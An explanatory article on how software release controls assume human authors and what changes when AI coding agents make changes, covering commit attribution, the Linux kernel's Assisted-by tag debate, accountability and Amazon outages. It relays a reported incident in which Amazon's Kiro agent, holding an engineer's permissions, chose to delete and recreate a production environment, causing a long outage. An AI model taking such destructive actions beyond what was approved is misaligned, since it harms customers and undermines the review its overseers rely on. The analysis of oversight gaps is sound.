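# Release controls that assume a human author, and what happens to them when an AI agent makes the change

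## What are these release controls, and where do they assume a person?

Release controls are the rules and technical checks that govern how a software change reaches production, the live systems that customers use. Most software organisations use some mix of five controls: commit attribution records who wrote each change, review has a second person read it, separation of duties divides sensitive work so that nobody can finish it alone, a change advisory board meets to discuss planned changes, and a code freeze forbids changes at certain times. All five developed when people wrote nearly every change.

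Many changes now come from deployed agents, which are AI systems that can act in an organisation's tools, such as by editing files or running commands, without a person carrying out each step. Agents also open pull requests, which are proposed changes to a code repository that other people can review before anyone merges them. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) reports an agent's mark on 17.8% of the 1,990 most recent public pull requests it sampled on GitHub, the code-hosting platform, at the end of November 2026. A separate measure for October, across 32 programming languages, was 30.1%. Both figures are minimums because they count only work that carries a visible mark.

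### The path of one change

As an example, a billing service rounds each line of an invoice to a whole cent before adding the lines up, so three charges of 33.4 cents come to 99 cents. Rounding only the total would give a dollar. Someone in finance asks for that change in a ticket, which is an entry in the team's task tracker. In the first version of this example, an engineer does the work by hand.

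She starts a side branch, a separate line of the repository's history, and edits the code there. She saves her edits as a commit, which is a snapshot of the files with a message and facts about its origin. SLSA's *Source*, the source-code part of a security framework for software supply chains, includes the author, the time and the parent revision among those facts, and treats the snapshot as one that cannot be changed. A commit message can end in commit trailers, structured lines such as Signed-off-by or Co-authored-by, which often name other people involved.

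Next she opens a pull request, which shows the old and new code line by line. This starts automated checks, such as tests that compute sample invoices and scanners that look for passwords left in the code. The company releases from the main branch, which is usually a protected branch, meaning that the hosting platform will not update it unless set conditions are met. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes the common conditions. Required checks must come back as successful, skipped or neutral, and a set number of people with write access must approve the change. If the billing files have a code owner, a person or team assigned to approve changes to particular files, that owner must approve too. GitHub can also cancel an approval when someone alters the change afterwards, but only if the team turns that setting on.

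Here the engineer is the proposer, who puts the change forward, and her colleague is an approver, whose consent allows a change to be merged or released. Once the conditions are met, one of them merges the code into the main branch. Busy repositories often add a merge queue, which reruns the checks on each change combined with the latest main branch and any pull requests ahead of it in the queue, because two changes that pass separately can still fail together.

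After a change is merged, an automated pipeline deploys it by building the software and installing it in production. AWS's *Balancing speed and safety*, a security guide from Amazon's cloud division, recommends another human approval just before installation in production, after the team has tested the assembled system. If the invoices still come out wrong, the team reverts (undoes) the change. The revert rate is the share of merged changes that teams later revert.

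Attribution happens at the commit. It ties the new rounding rule to a name, so whoever finds a wrong invoice six months later knows whom to ask. Review happens on the pull request, where a colleague can catch a mistake or object to the idea. Separation of duties is the broader principle of dividing a sensitive task so that no one person can complete it alone. For source code, this usually means two-party review, in which two trusted people must agree to a change before the repository accepts it.

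A change advisory board is a group that meets to assess and authorise planned changes to production. It typically considers the rounding change shortly before deployment, and its members want to know when the change goes out, what else goes out that day and how to undo it. A code freeze blocks changes for a period, or allows them only by exception; a retailer might freeze its systems over the busiest shopping weeks. A change window is a period in which the organisation permits changes.

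An organisation can enforce a freeze by permission or by instruction. If it locks the branch on GitHub, the freeze is enforced by permission, because the branch becomes read-only and GitHub rejects changes to it. If a manager posts a message asking everyone to hold off merging until Monday, the freeze is enforced by instruction and holds only if the people who read it comply. The same distinction applies to the other controls, and a single control can mix the two. For instance, GitHub's branch rules do not apply to administrators unless the organisation chooses to include them, so for an administrator a required review may be closer to an instruction.

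### Three ways in for an agent

Now suppose the engineer asks an agent to change how the service rounds invoices instead of writing the code herself, and the agent opens the pull request. She is then the requester, the person who gave the agent the task that led to the change. How the agent's work enters the release path strongly affects what the controls can do with it.

An agent's change may enter **under the engineer's own account**, because many agents run on a developer's computer and use the developer's login. Tietze (2025), in *Be Honest When Claude Code Writes Your Software*, explains that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, by default commits under the user's name and adds a Co-authored-by line for itself. Tietze thinks developers should name the agent as author when they leave the commit to it. GitHub's command-line agent, Copilot CLI, also runs on the user's machine. It asks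 permission before it modifies files or runs commands that may be dangerous, but the user can grant every permission in advance. GitHub states in the *Application card* for its agents that users are "ultimately responsible" for the commands Copilot CLI executes. A branch rule that checks accounts will treat all this work as the engineer's.

An agent can also submit a change **under its own account, through a pull request**. The Copilot cloud agent, which runs on GitHub's servers, takes a task from an issue (GitHub's term for a ticket), creates a branch, writes the code and opens a pull request. According to GitHub, it can push only to that one branch, so it cannot write directly to the main branch. Its commits name Copilot as the author and the person who set the task as co-author, the reverse of Claude Code's default. The invoice change arrives this way, with the agent as proposer and the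 engineer as co-author.

Both of these routes are common. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, studied 92,042 review comments on agent pull requests in 2,034 GitHub repositories. Copilot, Devin and Google's Jules opened their pull requests from bot accounts. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and, mostly, Cursor used the developer's account, and their pull requests received 53% of the comments. Opening a pull request also doesn't guarantee that anyone reads it. Amplifying examined 268 merged agent pull requests from July and August 2026, in repositories that belonged to organisations or had at least ten stars, and found that 44% had a human reviewer other than the author.

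Finally, an agent can act **directly on production, with no pull request**. An agent with the right credentials could log in to the billing server and change the rounding there, without creating anything for a reviewer to check. Something like this seems to have happened at Amazon in December 2025. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays a Financial Times report, citing four people familiar with the matter, that engineers let Amazon's Kiro agent carry out certain changes and that it chose to delete and recreate an environment. A 13-hour interruption followed. The newspaper also reported that Amazon's cloud division gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person operating them, and that the engineers did not need the second approval such changes normally require.

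Amazon disputes that AI was the cause. It blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It says the damage was limited to one service, a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions. Still, both accounts describe permissions that were too broad, and Amazon says it has since made peer review mandatory for production access. The case shows that the routes can overlap, since by the newspaper's account the agent acted on production with an engineer's permissions.

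### What a human author supplies without anyone asking

Few of these controls state everything they require of an author, because human authors used to meet those requirements by default. The six most important are that the author has one stable identity, knows why the change was made, exercises judgment separate from the reviewer's, can face consequences, produces a limited amount of work, and understands the unwritten rules.

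Attribution depends on a stable identity. Under SLSA, platforms should attribute activity to authenticated identities and must record who changed a branch and when. This record is useful because an account normally belongs to one person, and the engineer who changed the rounding in March still uses the same account in September. Agents make the link between account and person less reliable. GitHub's *Copilot-authored pull requests now included in author searches* (2026) announced that a search for one person's pull requests now also returns those that Copilot opened on that person's behalf. This helps an engineer keep track of her own work, but someone investigating a wrong invoice would need more than that search to distinguish what she wrote from what she asked Copilot to write.

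A reviewer of the invoice change can see that the rounding has moved from the lines to the total. The code does not show that finance asked for this, or that the engineer considered another method and dropped it, but the reviewer can ask her. Research at Microsoft, which Farrag cites, found that understanding the change is the reviewer's central difficulty, so it helps a great deal if the author can answer questions. An optional GitHub setting blocks a merge until people have resolved every comment on the pull request, and it works best when somebody can explain the code. GitHub has built a partial substitute for asking the author when its own agent writes the code. *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) describes a commit trailer that links each of the agent's commits to the full log of the session behind it. But if the engineer typed only "round the total, not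 the lines", finance's reasons may not be in the log.

Two-party review depends on two people thinking about a change: the engineer who writes the code and the colleague who approves it. SLSA's definition of a "trusted person" specifies a human. If an agent writes the code and the engineer who requested it approves it, the record shows two accounts, but perhaps only one person has thought about the change. GitHub has a rule against this for Copilot. Where a repository requires approvals, GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says that the requester's approval of the agent's pull request won't count toward the required number, so another reviewer has to approve it.

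Several controls also rely on the author being exposed to consequences, though this is harder to see in the tools. An engineer knows while writing a rounding change that if it overcharges ten thousand customers, she will have to explain it to colleagues. Incident reviews, such as the Correction of Error process that Amazon says it has used for more than two decades, teach people to be more careful next time. GitHub's default exemption for administrators makes most sense on the same assumption, since an administrator who abuses it could lose their job and reputation. A company can withdraw an agent or rewrite its instructions after a bad release, but it is much less clear that this prospect makes the agent more careful beforehand.

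The change advisory board also depends on people writing code slowly. A board that meets for an hour each week can review six changes at ten minutes each. This may be enough when a handful of engineers are preparing releases by hand, but AWS points out that a single agent can open dozens of pull requests in an afternoon. Not all of them would go to a board, but somebody has to decide which ones do. In the same guide, AWS warns against sending everything to a person, because overloaded reviewers start to approve by reflex.

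Some rules are unwritten, including some about the code. In one case that Farrag quotes, an agent had changed some documentation, and a reviewer pointed it to a more common pattern that used a function already defined elsewhere in the repository. In that study, 6.5% of the comments on agent pull requests named an existing item outside the change, and the method probably missed many more. Such comments became more common in larger repositories for human pull requests too, and Farrag did not establish a robust difference between the two groups, so the problem should not be treated as peculiar to agents. Still, a person who stays on a team picks these rules up. AWS says in its guide that agents lack the security context that an experienced developer carries implicitly. It recommends writing that context into an instruction file, a text that the agent loads at the start of each session to learn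 how it should work. AWS describes the effect of such files as a strong default, not a guarantee.

A code freeze that exists only as a message depends heavily on unwritten rules. "No risky changes this week" leaves each engineer to judge what counts as risky. Suppose finance closes its books in the last two days of the month, and the billing team has always left invoices alone until finance finishes. An engineer who has been through a few month-ends would know to hold back the rounding change without looking anything up. The agent has only the ticket, the code and its instructions, so it may not know to wait unless one of them mentions the month-end close.

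## What does a commit record say about who wrote a change?

Six months after the rounding change goes live, a customer disputes an invoice, and someone at the company has to find out where the total came from. They would usually start with `git blame`, a command in Git, the version-control system that GitHub and most other code hosts use. For each line of a file, the command shows the last commit that changed it, along with the commit's date and the author's name, which Git has not verified.

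### Names, trailers and signatures

A Git commit has an author field for whoever wrote the change and a committer field for whoever put it into the repository. Each holds a name, an email address and a time. The two usually match, but they can differ when one person applies another's work. In July 2026, for example, Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the Linux kernel's documentation, applied a patch (a change sent by email) from another kernel developer, Christian Brauner. Corbet (2026) posted the result under the title *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, with Brauner still listed as the author.

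Git normally copies the author's and committer's names from settings on the user's own computer. Anyone can type a colleague's name and address into those settings, or give a different author for a single commit with the `--author` option. GitHub matches the address to an account, so a commit with a borrowed address can appear beside the wrong person's picture. Git computes each commit's identifier from everything in the commit, including the names, so nobody can later correct or falsify the author field without changing the identifiers of that commit and every commit built on it.

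Git accepts whatever the user types in a trailer. Some projects run scripts over trailers, but a script can only check their form. Bommarito's patch *checkpatch: recognize Assisted-by: tag* changed the kernel's script so that it stopped checking for a person's name and email address in a trailer that names an AI model. The script still could not verify whether that model had written anything.

A cryptographic signature is much harder to fake. The signer uses a private key, which is a secret file or a hardware device, to compute a code from the commit's contents, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature proves that the signer had access to the private key and signed exactly those contents, but not that the key's owner wrote the code or even looked at it. If the engineer has set Git to sign every commit, an agent working in her terminal can produce commits with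 her valid signature. A hardware key that needs a touch for each signature at least shows that a person was there. When a team squashes several commits into one at the merge, the original signatures do not carry over to the new commit.

SLSA requires the hosting platform to record who updated a branch. This record is more reliable than the author field because whoever made the update had to log in. But if the agent used an engineer's login, the record still names the engineer.

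### What a sign-off certifies

Despite its name, a Signed-off-by line is an ordinary trailer, which `git commit -s` adds using the name in the user's settings. It gets its meaning from the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that the kernel project adopted in 2004, after a company called SCO alleged that Linux contained its code. Someone who signs off certifies one of three things:

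- they created the contribution, at least in part, and have the right to submit it under the project's licence;
- it builds on earlier work whose licence gives them the right to submit it;
- they received it from another person who certified one of these, and they have not modified it.

They also accept that the project will keep a public record of the contribution and their name. They do not certify that they wrote every line or that the code works. Brauner's patch has two sign-offs, his own and Corbet's, and the second mainly records that Corbet handled the change.

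This certificate is hard to apply to a change made by an agent. The third option requires another person to have certified the work, so an engineer can't treat the agent as her source. She has to rely on the first or second, and if she typed one sentence and the agent did the rest, people could reasonably disagree about whether she created the change "in part".

The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* policy prohibits AI agents from adding Signed-off-by tags, because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The human submitter must review all AI-generated code, ensure it complies with the licensing rules, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility for the contribution. An assistant that finds and fixes a bug must leave the result for a person to review and must never send anything itself.

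The ban on agents signing off relies largely on instructions. If an agent runs `git commit -s` on the engineer's computer, it adds the same sign-off line she would have added, and a maintainer who receives the patch can't tell the difference.

### The kernel's label for AI help

A sign-off identifies a responsible person but doesn't show whether an AI wrote the code. In the documentation for Linux 7.0, from early 2026, the kernel developers asked for another trailer to record this. It takes the form `Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION`, followed by any specialised analysis tools, for example `Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse`. According to the kernel's guide to submitting patches, leaving the line out could hurt a patch's chances of acceptance.

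Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development, expected little from such rules. He wrote on the kernel mailing list in January that people who send in "AI slop" would never label it and that the documentation was for good actors (Torvalds, 2026).

By July some of the good actors wanted changes too. On 1 July Brauner proposed shortening the line to `Assisted-by: LLM` (large language model). He thought that naming the model gave proprietary software companies free advertising and gave reviewers little or no information. Theodore Ts'o added that some developers might be using unreleased products whose names were not public (quoted in Carvalho Chehab, 2026).

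On 2 July another kernel developer, Jeff Layton, proposed dropping the requirement in a patch titled *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*. He gave three reasons, which Pinchart (2026) quotes in a reply: not everyone followed the rule, the tag was free advertising for LLM companies, and it wasn't clear why the project wanted the information.

Several people objected to the first reason. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable kernel releases, answered that the project should get people to follow the rule, and Corbet said that in his experience many people didn't know about it. Lorenzo Stoakes, whom Pinchart quotes in another reply, asked whether the kernel should drop all its rules, since none of them is universally followed. That is a fair reply, but this rule is unusually hard to enforce. A maintainer can point to badly formatted code, but a contributor who left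 out the tag can deny having used an AI, and as one participant in the discussion of Brauner's proposal observed, there is no definite proof either way. The participant believed this had already happened in the kernel's memory-management code.

Maintainers in the thread about Layton's patch answered his third reason directly, saying they used the information to decide how to review a patch and how much priority to give it. One said this required only something a person could read when the patch arrived, not a tag. Others wanted to know what the AI had done. Brauner (2026) quotes a suggestion for comments after the tag, ranging from "translate commit message" to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". Konstantin Ryabitsev, another kernel developer, found it easy to get an agent to write such notes. One of his commits has the line `Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]`.

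The Linux kernel project adopted the shorter tag at first. Corbet was nervous about applying Brauner's patch without a consensus, and he said that at least one maintainer was stripping the tags out of patches before applying them. According to the kernel's commit log, Torvalds merged the change on 20 August. After that, the tag requested in the kernel documentation was just `Assisted-by: LLM`.

Seven weeks later, on 8 October, the annual Maintainers Summit, a meeting of roughly 30 kernel developers, agreed to drop the tag, according to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026), which draws on a report by the news site LWN. Corbet told the meeting that the project should either enforce the requirement or abandon it. Thomas Gleixner half-joked that the kernel needed a `Not-assisted-by` tag instead, while Shuah Khan still found the existing tag useful.

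Sasha Levin posted a patch to remove the requirement the next day. A week later, Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reported that Kroah-Hartman had come to support removing it and that the patch had not yet been merged. The official text now has no attribution section and doesn't mention the tag, but it still includes the rules on sign-offs.

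The developers still supported disclosure. Pinchart had pointed out in July that a separate kernel document on generated content still contains a request for contributors to disclose their use of such tools, and Levin's patch doesn't change that document. Developers at the Summit suggested that contributors put the information in the cover letter, the email that introduces a series of patches. Ryabitsev had argued for the cover letter in July 2025, in a discussion titled *docs: submitting-patches: (AI?) Tool disclosure tag* (2025). The cover letter gives reviewers the information when they need it, but it isn't normally part of the commit, so someone who investigates a fault later has to find it in the mailing-list archive.

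### How much AI work goes unlabelled?

Corbet counted 706 tagged commits in the first test release of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total. For version 7.3, LWN counted 1,884 tagged commits out of 18,533, or about 10%. These percentages are shares of all commits. The share of AI-assisted commits that were tagged is harder to work out, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted commits there were.

Dave Airlie, who maintains the kernel's graphics code, told the Summit that roughly 90% of contributors now use LLMs. His figure is a guess, and it includes people who may use an LLM only occasionally. Jakub Kicinski, who helps to maintain the networking code, wrote in August that a third to a half of the 648 patches his team had merged for the next release seemed to be minor AI-driven fixes and cleanups. If the same were true of the whole kernel, and 10% of all commits had the tag, then contributors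 labelled roughly 20% to 30% of the AI-driven ones. This estimate is crude, because networking may be unusual and Kicinski was judging by appearance, but it suggests that most AI work entered the kernel without a label while the rule was in force.

### Labels on work that no AI did

Labels can also be wrong in the other direction. In March 2026 VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, gained a setting, off by default, that adds a `Co-authored-by: Copilot` line to commits containing AI-generated code. According to It's FOSS's *Typical Microsoft!* (2026), a Microsoft product manager proposed in April turning it on, at its broadest option, for everyone who hadn't chosen a setting. Dmitriy Vasyura, an engineer on the VS Code team, reviewed the change and merged it on 16 April, without a release note.

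The broadest option was meant to cover any use of AI, including accepting an autocomplete suggestion. Developers soon reported the trailer on commits they had made with the editor's AI features switched off. VS Code added the trailer after the user had finished the message, so users could not see and delete it before committing. One developer discarded a commit message that Copilot had suggested and wrote a new one by hand, but the commit still listed Copilot as co-author.

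Vasyura apologised on the discussion site Hacker News for turning the feature on without enough scrutiny. He said there had been no ill intent, and that the team had wanted to support something some customers expect for AI-generated code. Microsoft switched the default back to off and fixed the faulty detection. These changes didn't correct commits that developers had already published, since removing the trailer would change the identifier of every later commit. Anyone who searches those weeks of history for Copilot's work will find some commits by people who weren't using it.

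### The invoice commit under each scheme

Suppose the engineer is called Hanna Berg. She asks Claude Code to round the total instead of the lines, reads the result and commits it from her own computer. If her company had followed the kernel's original rules, the commit would look like this (the addresses in these examples are invented, and the author line is a separate field above the message):

```
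Author: Hanna Berg <hanna@example.com>

Round the invoice total instead of each line

Three charges of 33.4 cents came to 99 cents.
Finance asked for this change in ticket 2181.

Assisted-by: Claude:claude-opus-4-6
Signed-off-by: Hanna Berg <hanna@example.com>
```

Under the August rules, the first trailer would be just `Assisted-by: LLM`. Under the current rules it disappears, and the commit is identical to one that she wrote by hand:

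```
Author: Hanna Berg <hanna@example.com>

Round the invoice total instead of each line

Three charges of 33.4 cents came to 99 cents.
Finance asked for this change in ticket 2181.

Signed-off-by: Hanna Berg <hanna@example.com>
```

Claude Code's own default gives the agent a co-author line and adds no sign-off:

```
Author: Hanna Berg <hanna@example.com>

Round the invoice total instead of each line

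Three charges of 33.4 cents came to 99 cents.
Finance asked for this change in ticket 2181.

Co-authored-by: Claude <claude@example.com>
```

If she gives the task to GitHub's cloud agent, the two names trade places and the message gains a link:

```
Author: Copilot <copilot@example.com>

Round the invoice total instead of each line

Three charges of 33.4 cents came to 99 cents.
Finance asked for this change in ticket 2181.

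Co-authored-by: Hanna Berg <hanna@example.com>
Agent-Logs-Url: (link to the session log)
```

| Scheme | What the commit shows about the AI | Hanna's role | Sign-off | Session log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kernel, Linux 7.0 | Agent and model | Author | Yes | No |
| Kernel, August 2026 | An LLM helped | Author | Yes | No |
| Kernel, now | Nothing | Author | Yes | No |
| Claude Code default | Agent | Author | No | No |
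| GitHub cloud agent | Agent | Co-author | No | Yes |

GitHub's scheme gives the investigator the most information. The log should show what Hanna asked for and what the agent did, and GitHub offers the link for both code review and later audits. But unless the company also asks for a sign-off, the commit contains no statement that anyone had the right to submit the code. Because "co-author" means the agent in Claude Code's commits and the requester in Copilot's, a script that treats every co-author as a person who wrote code will get both cases wrong.

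No scheme in the table records which lines Hanna rewrote after the agent finished. For the disputed invoice, the most useful part of the commit record may be the ticket number, which leads to finance's request whichever scheme the company uses.

### Which uses of attribution survive

The team can trace a fault to a change as well as ever. `git blame` finds the commit that altered the rounding, and the commit shows what else changed and what the code looked like before. The team can undo the change without knowing who wrote it.

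Asking the person named in a commit works if that person understood the change. Torvalds defended the decision to drop the tag on roughly this ground, arguing that contributors should understand what they are doing whatever tools they use. Hanna can explain the agent's code in September if she read it closely. If she skimmed it, she has to work it out from the code like anybody else, and a session log may help the investigator more than she can.

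For licensing, the sign-off still names a human who vouches for the right to submit the code, but there is no longer a reliable record of which parts an AI produced. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a blog post critical of the kernel's decision, quotes guidance from the US Copyright Office that people who register a work containing AI-generated text should claim the human-authored portions. The post argues that without labels, nobody will be able to enforce the kernel's licence in the United States. This is one blogger's legal opinion, and the post concedes that case law has not settled the question. Still, a company that needed to separate AI-generated code from human-written code could not do it from sign-offs.

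Stricter projects have a similar problem. Gentoo, a Linux distribution, bans AI-generated contributions, and the operating system NetBSD requires written approval for them, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). Both rules depend heavily on contributors admitting that they used AI.

Missing labels do the most harm to statistics. LPAR argues that without the tag, nobody can readily tell whether LLM-generated code is behind the kernel's defects. The tag could not have settled that either, because so many AI-assisted patches are unlabelled that a comparison of tagged and untagged commits would have put AI work in both groups. A company is better placed to count AI changes, because it can require its agents to work under their own accounts and use the platform's record, while the kernel accepts patches by email from anyone.

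## Who answers for a change that an agent made?

Suppose the rounding change turns out to have a fault. The agent changed how the billing service totals an invoice but left the refund code alone, and that code still rounds each line. A customer who paid a dollar for three charges of 33.4 cents now gets only 99 cents back. Hanna asked for the change and a colleague approved it. Her company's policy is that somebody is always accountable for a change to billing, but "accountable" can mean at least four things:

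- able to explain the change, including why it works the way it does;
- obliged to repair it if it goes wrong;
- open to sanction, such as a poor appraisal, loss of access or dismissal;
- legally liable, so that a court or a contract can make them pay.

When an engineer writes her own code, she usually bears all of the first three, and her employer bears most of the fourth. When an agent makes the change, the four can be split among five parties: the agent, the requester, the approver, the agent's owner (the person or team in the company that set it up and decides what it may do) and the vendor that sells it.

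| | Agent | Requester | Approver | Agent's owner | Vendor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explain | Only from the code and the log | The purpose, and the code if she read it | As much as he read | Why the agent had access | How the product works in general |
| Repair | Can do the work but has no duty | Usually | If team rules say so | If nobody else does | Faults in the product only |
| Sanction | No deterrent effect | Yes | Yes | Yes | Can lose the customer |
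| Legal liability | No | Rarely in person | Rarely in person | Mostly through the company | Limited by contract |

The agent is poorly placed to explain the change because, as *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out, there is no colleague to ask once its session ends. A new session can read the code and the old log and give a plausible reason for leaving the refunds alone, but anyone else on the team could do the same.

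Agents do much better at repair. In *Who Finishes the Job*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed 6,774 merged agent pull requests in popular open-source repositories, mostly from the first half of 2025. Of 263 later fixes that they verified, the same agent (meaning the same product) opened the pull request for 69.6% and a person did for 27.4%. The figures don't show who noticed the fault, so a person may still have had to spot it and ask for the fix.

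Earlier research that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite found that developers fix their own bugs mainly because they feel responsible for their code, and that they feel less ownership as agents become more autonomous. Agents' changes also needed more repair, with odds of a verified fix 1.62 times those of human changes in the same repositories. A company that relies on engineers to look after their own code should therefore probably write down who looks after the code that agents write.

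Nobody can sue an agent, and it owns nothing with which to pay damages. Vendors limit their own liability by contract. Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, compared fourteen policy documents from nine providers and found that they consistently gave users rights in the output and responsibility for its correctness. Anthropic's consumer terms cap its total liability at $100 or the amount the user paid, whichever is greater. Cursor and Replit require users to cover the vendor's losses from certain claims. OpenAI offers business customers some protection against claims over output, but not if they disabled or ignored the relevant safety features.

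The duty to check the output varies more. Farrag and Saber (2026) found in *Where Accountability Lives* that GitHub's terms require individual users to review, test and validate AI output before using it. For customers with volume licences, they found no such duty in the three documents they searched, although other law may still impose one. All these terms govern only the relationship between vendor and customer. The person who is owed a cent would claim it from Hanna's company, because employers are generally liable to outsiders for mistakes their staff make at work.

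### The argument that nobody answers

Sanction is the hardest of the four to place. The argument that it fails has four premises:

1. Sanction deters only those who care about it.
2. The agent does not care about it, so any sanction has to fall on a person, usually the one whose name is on the change.
3. That person did not make the choices in the change.
4. Punishing people for choices they did not make is unfair and does little to improve the choices.

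If all four hold, the company has nobody it can sanction both fairly and usefully.

Parts of this argument predate coding agents. *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, described the problem of "many hands". Teams and organisations build software, so when it harms someone there may be no individual who both caused the harm and was clearly at fault. One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s after failures in design, testing and reporting. She thought that organisations had allowed accountability to weaken, not that nobody was responsible. They could restore it, she argued, partly through clearer standards of care and strict liability, which makes a producer pay for harm without proof of fault.

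Using an agent increases the number of parties who may be responsible for a change. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) gives the example of a review agent that writes a confident but misleading security report, which a developer then approves without checking. If a breach follows, it is hard to say who is liable.

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people are responsible for a machine only if they can control it, which requires them to be able to predict its behaviour well enough. A machine that learns as it operates can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. Matthias thought that in those cases no person is responsible, and the machine cannot be responsible either.

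*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how blame for an accident in a highly automated system tends to land on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control. The operator absorbs the blame as a car's crumple zone absorbs a crash, except that this protects the technology rather than the person. Hanna should worry more about being blamed unfairly in this way than about Matthias's concern that nobody could fairly be blamed, because her name is in the commit.

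The first premise is true of deterrence, but companies also impose sanctions to stop a fault from happening again. After the rounding change, taking away the agent's access to billing would do that whether or not the agent cares. The second premise seems right for practical purposes, because the session that wrote the code is over before anyone complains about a refund.

The third premise is the weakest, because Hanna chose to use the agent, worded the request and decided how closely to read the result. Matthias's argument also applies less to pull requests than to the machines he had in mind. Hanna didn't need to predict what the agent would write, since she could read it before anyone merged it. She couldn't do that if the agent changed production directly, and the gap he described fits that case much better.

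### Testing the reply

Many developers reject the argument and hold that whoever deploys a tool answers for it. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) collects several such statements from well-known programmers. Armin Ronacher treats every line as his own responsibility, and Simon Willison calls it a dereliction of duty to deliver code without proof that it works. *Ten Simple Rules for AI-Assisted Coding in Science* (2025) likewise holds the scientist responsible for errors in published research. The Linux kernel also requires a human submitter to take full responsibility.

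This reply is an objection to the fourth premise, or at least to the part about fairness. A shop owner whose till overcharges customers has to refund them, even though somebody else designed the till. The reply seems plainly right about repair and legal liability, because neither depends on having made the faulty choice. Explanation and sanction depend more on what the person knew and did, so it matters how much of the change the requester read.

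**Hanna read the whole change.** She can explain the new code and is in nearly the same position as if she had written it. She might also have forgotten the refunds if she had written the code by hand. If the company would criticise an engineer for that oversight, it can fairly criticise her, so the reply works well here.

**Hanna read none of the change.** She can still explain why finance wanted it, and she can organise a repair. The company can blame her for choosing to submit it unread, though it would be odd to blame her for overlooking the refund code in a change she never opened. The threat of blame can make her more careful only if the company can tell whether she read the change. However, in the documentation for four coding agents and for GitHub's controls, Farrag and Saber found no record that would show whether users had done the checking that vendors' terms require. By default,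 for example, someone with write access must click a button before GitHub runs its automated workflows on a Copilot pull request, but the click has the same effect whether or not that person has read the change.

She may also have had little choice. One experienced developer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* admits to no longer reading most of the code. Some companies' measures have encouraged speed. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) acknowledged that Amazon had in some cases measured AI adoption or the number of code changes, because long-term outcomes are slow to appear and hard to isolate. Terkowitz calls such measures deeply flawed and recommends judging engineers by outcomes. If a company rewards a volume of changes that nobody could read and then punishes Hanna for not reading one, it has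 made her a moral crumple zone.

**No one requested the change.** Suppose the company runs an agent every night to tidy the billing code, and one night it makes the rounding change unprompted. Vendors have ways of linking such a change to a person. GitHub attributes an automation's pull requests to whoever created the automation, and does not let that person approve them. Its terms also make the owner of a machine account (an account meant for automated use) ultimately responsible for what the machine does. According to Farrag and Saber, Cursor's automations run under the account of the person who configured them until the company makes them team-owned, and then under a shared service account.

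The creator can answer for the schedule, the permissions and the decision to let the agent change billing. It is fair to sanction the creator for setting those carelessly. But the creator knows no more about last night's change than anybody else, and may have left the company. The approver could be the only person who has ever thought about the change, and if there was no approver, nobody has. So the company may have nobody who can explain it. Repair is easier to secure, because the company can assign it to a role, such as the billing team's on-call engineer, before the agent first runs.

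### Amazon's retail outages

A public dispute in March 2026 shows how hard it can be to establish even basic facts about who answered for what. The Financial Times reported that Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week, including one that stopped shoppers from checking out for about six hours. Amazon's retail technology teams discussed the outages at a meeting on 10 March.

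The Financial Times cited internal Amazon briefings and emails. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) relays its report that one briefing described a "trend of incidents" over several months and listed AI-assisted changes among the factors. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, reportedly wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need sign-off from more senior engineers for their AI-assisted changes. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* presented this as a rule already in force. According to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), the Financial Times also saw two versions of the document for the meeting, and someone had removed the reference to generative AI from the later one.

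Amazon published a rebuttal saying that the meeting was routine, that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI. It said the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial assertions, but Amazon didn't specify which ones, so the rebuttal does not establish that the newspaper withdrew its report about senior sign-off.

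The two accounts of the causes may conflict less than they seem to. The briefing reportedly covered AI-assisted changes since the third quarter of 2025, while Amazon counted incidents from a period of about a week. An engineer who acts on an AI's advice has also arguably made an AI-assisted change, even without using AI-written code. The accounts directly conflict on the sign-off rule. Treadwell may have proposed a rule that Amazon never adopted, but this is a guess. Several outlets reported a different measure, based on internal documents. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* describes 90 days of extra friction for software changes on roughly 335 critical retail systems.

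Amazon attributed the AI-related incident to "user error" and said the cause was unrelated to AI. It had also blamed user error for the AWS outage in December. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, argues that the company blamed its engineers to protect its AI products, after laying off thousands of staff and pressing the rest to use the tools. The incident resembles a moral crumple zone, since the engineer took the blame for trusting a tool that the company supplied. But Amazon also faulted its own systems for letting the error spread so widely, and it updated its internal guidance.

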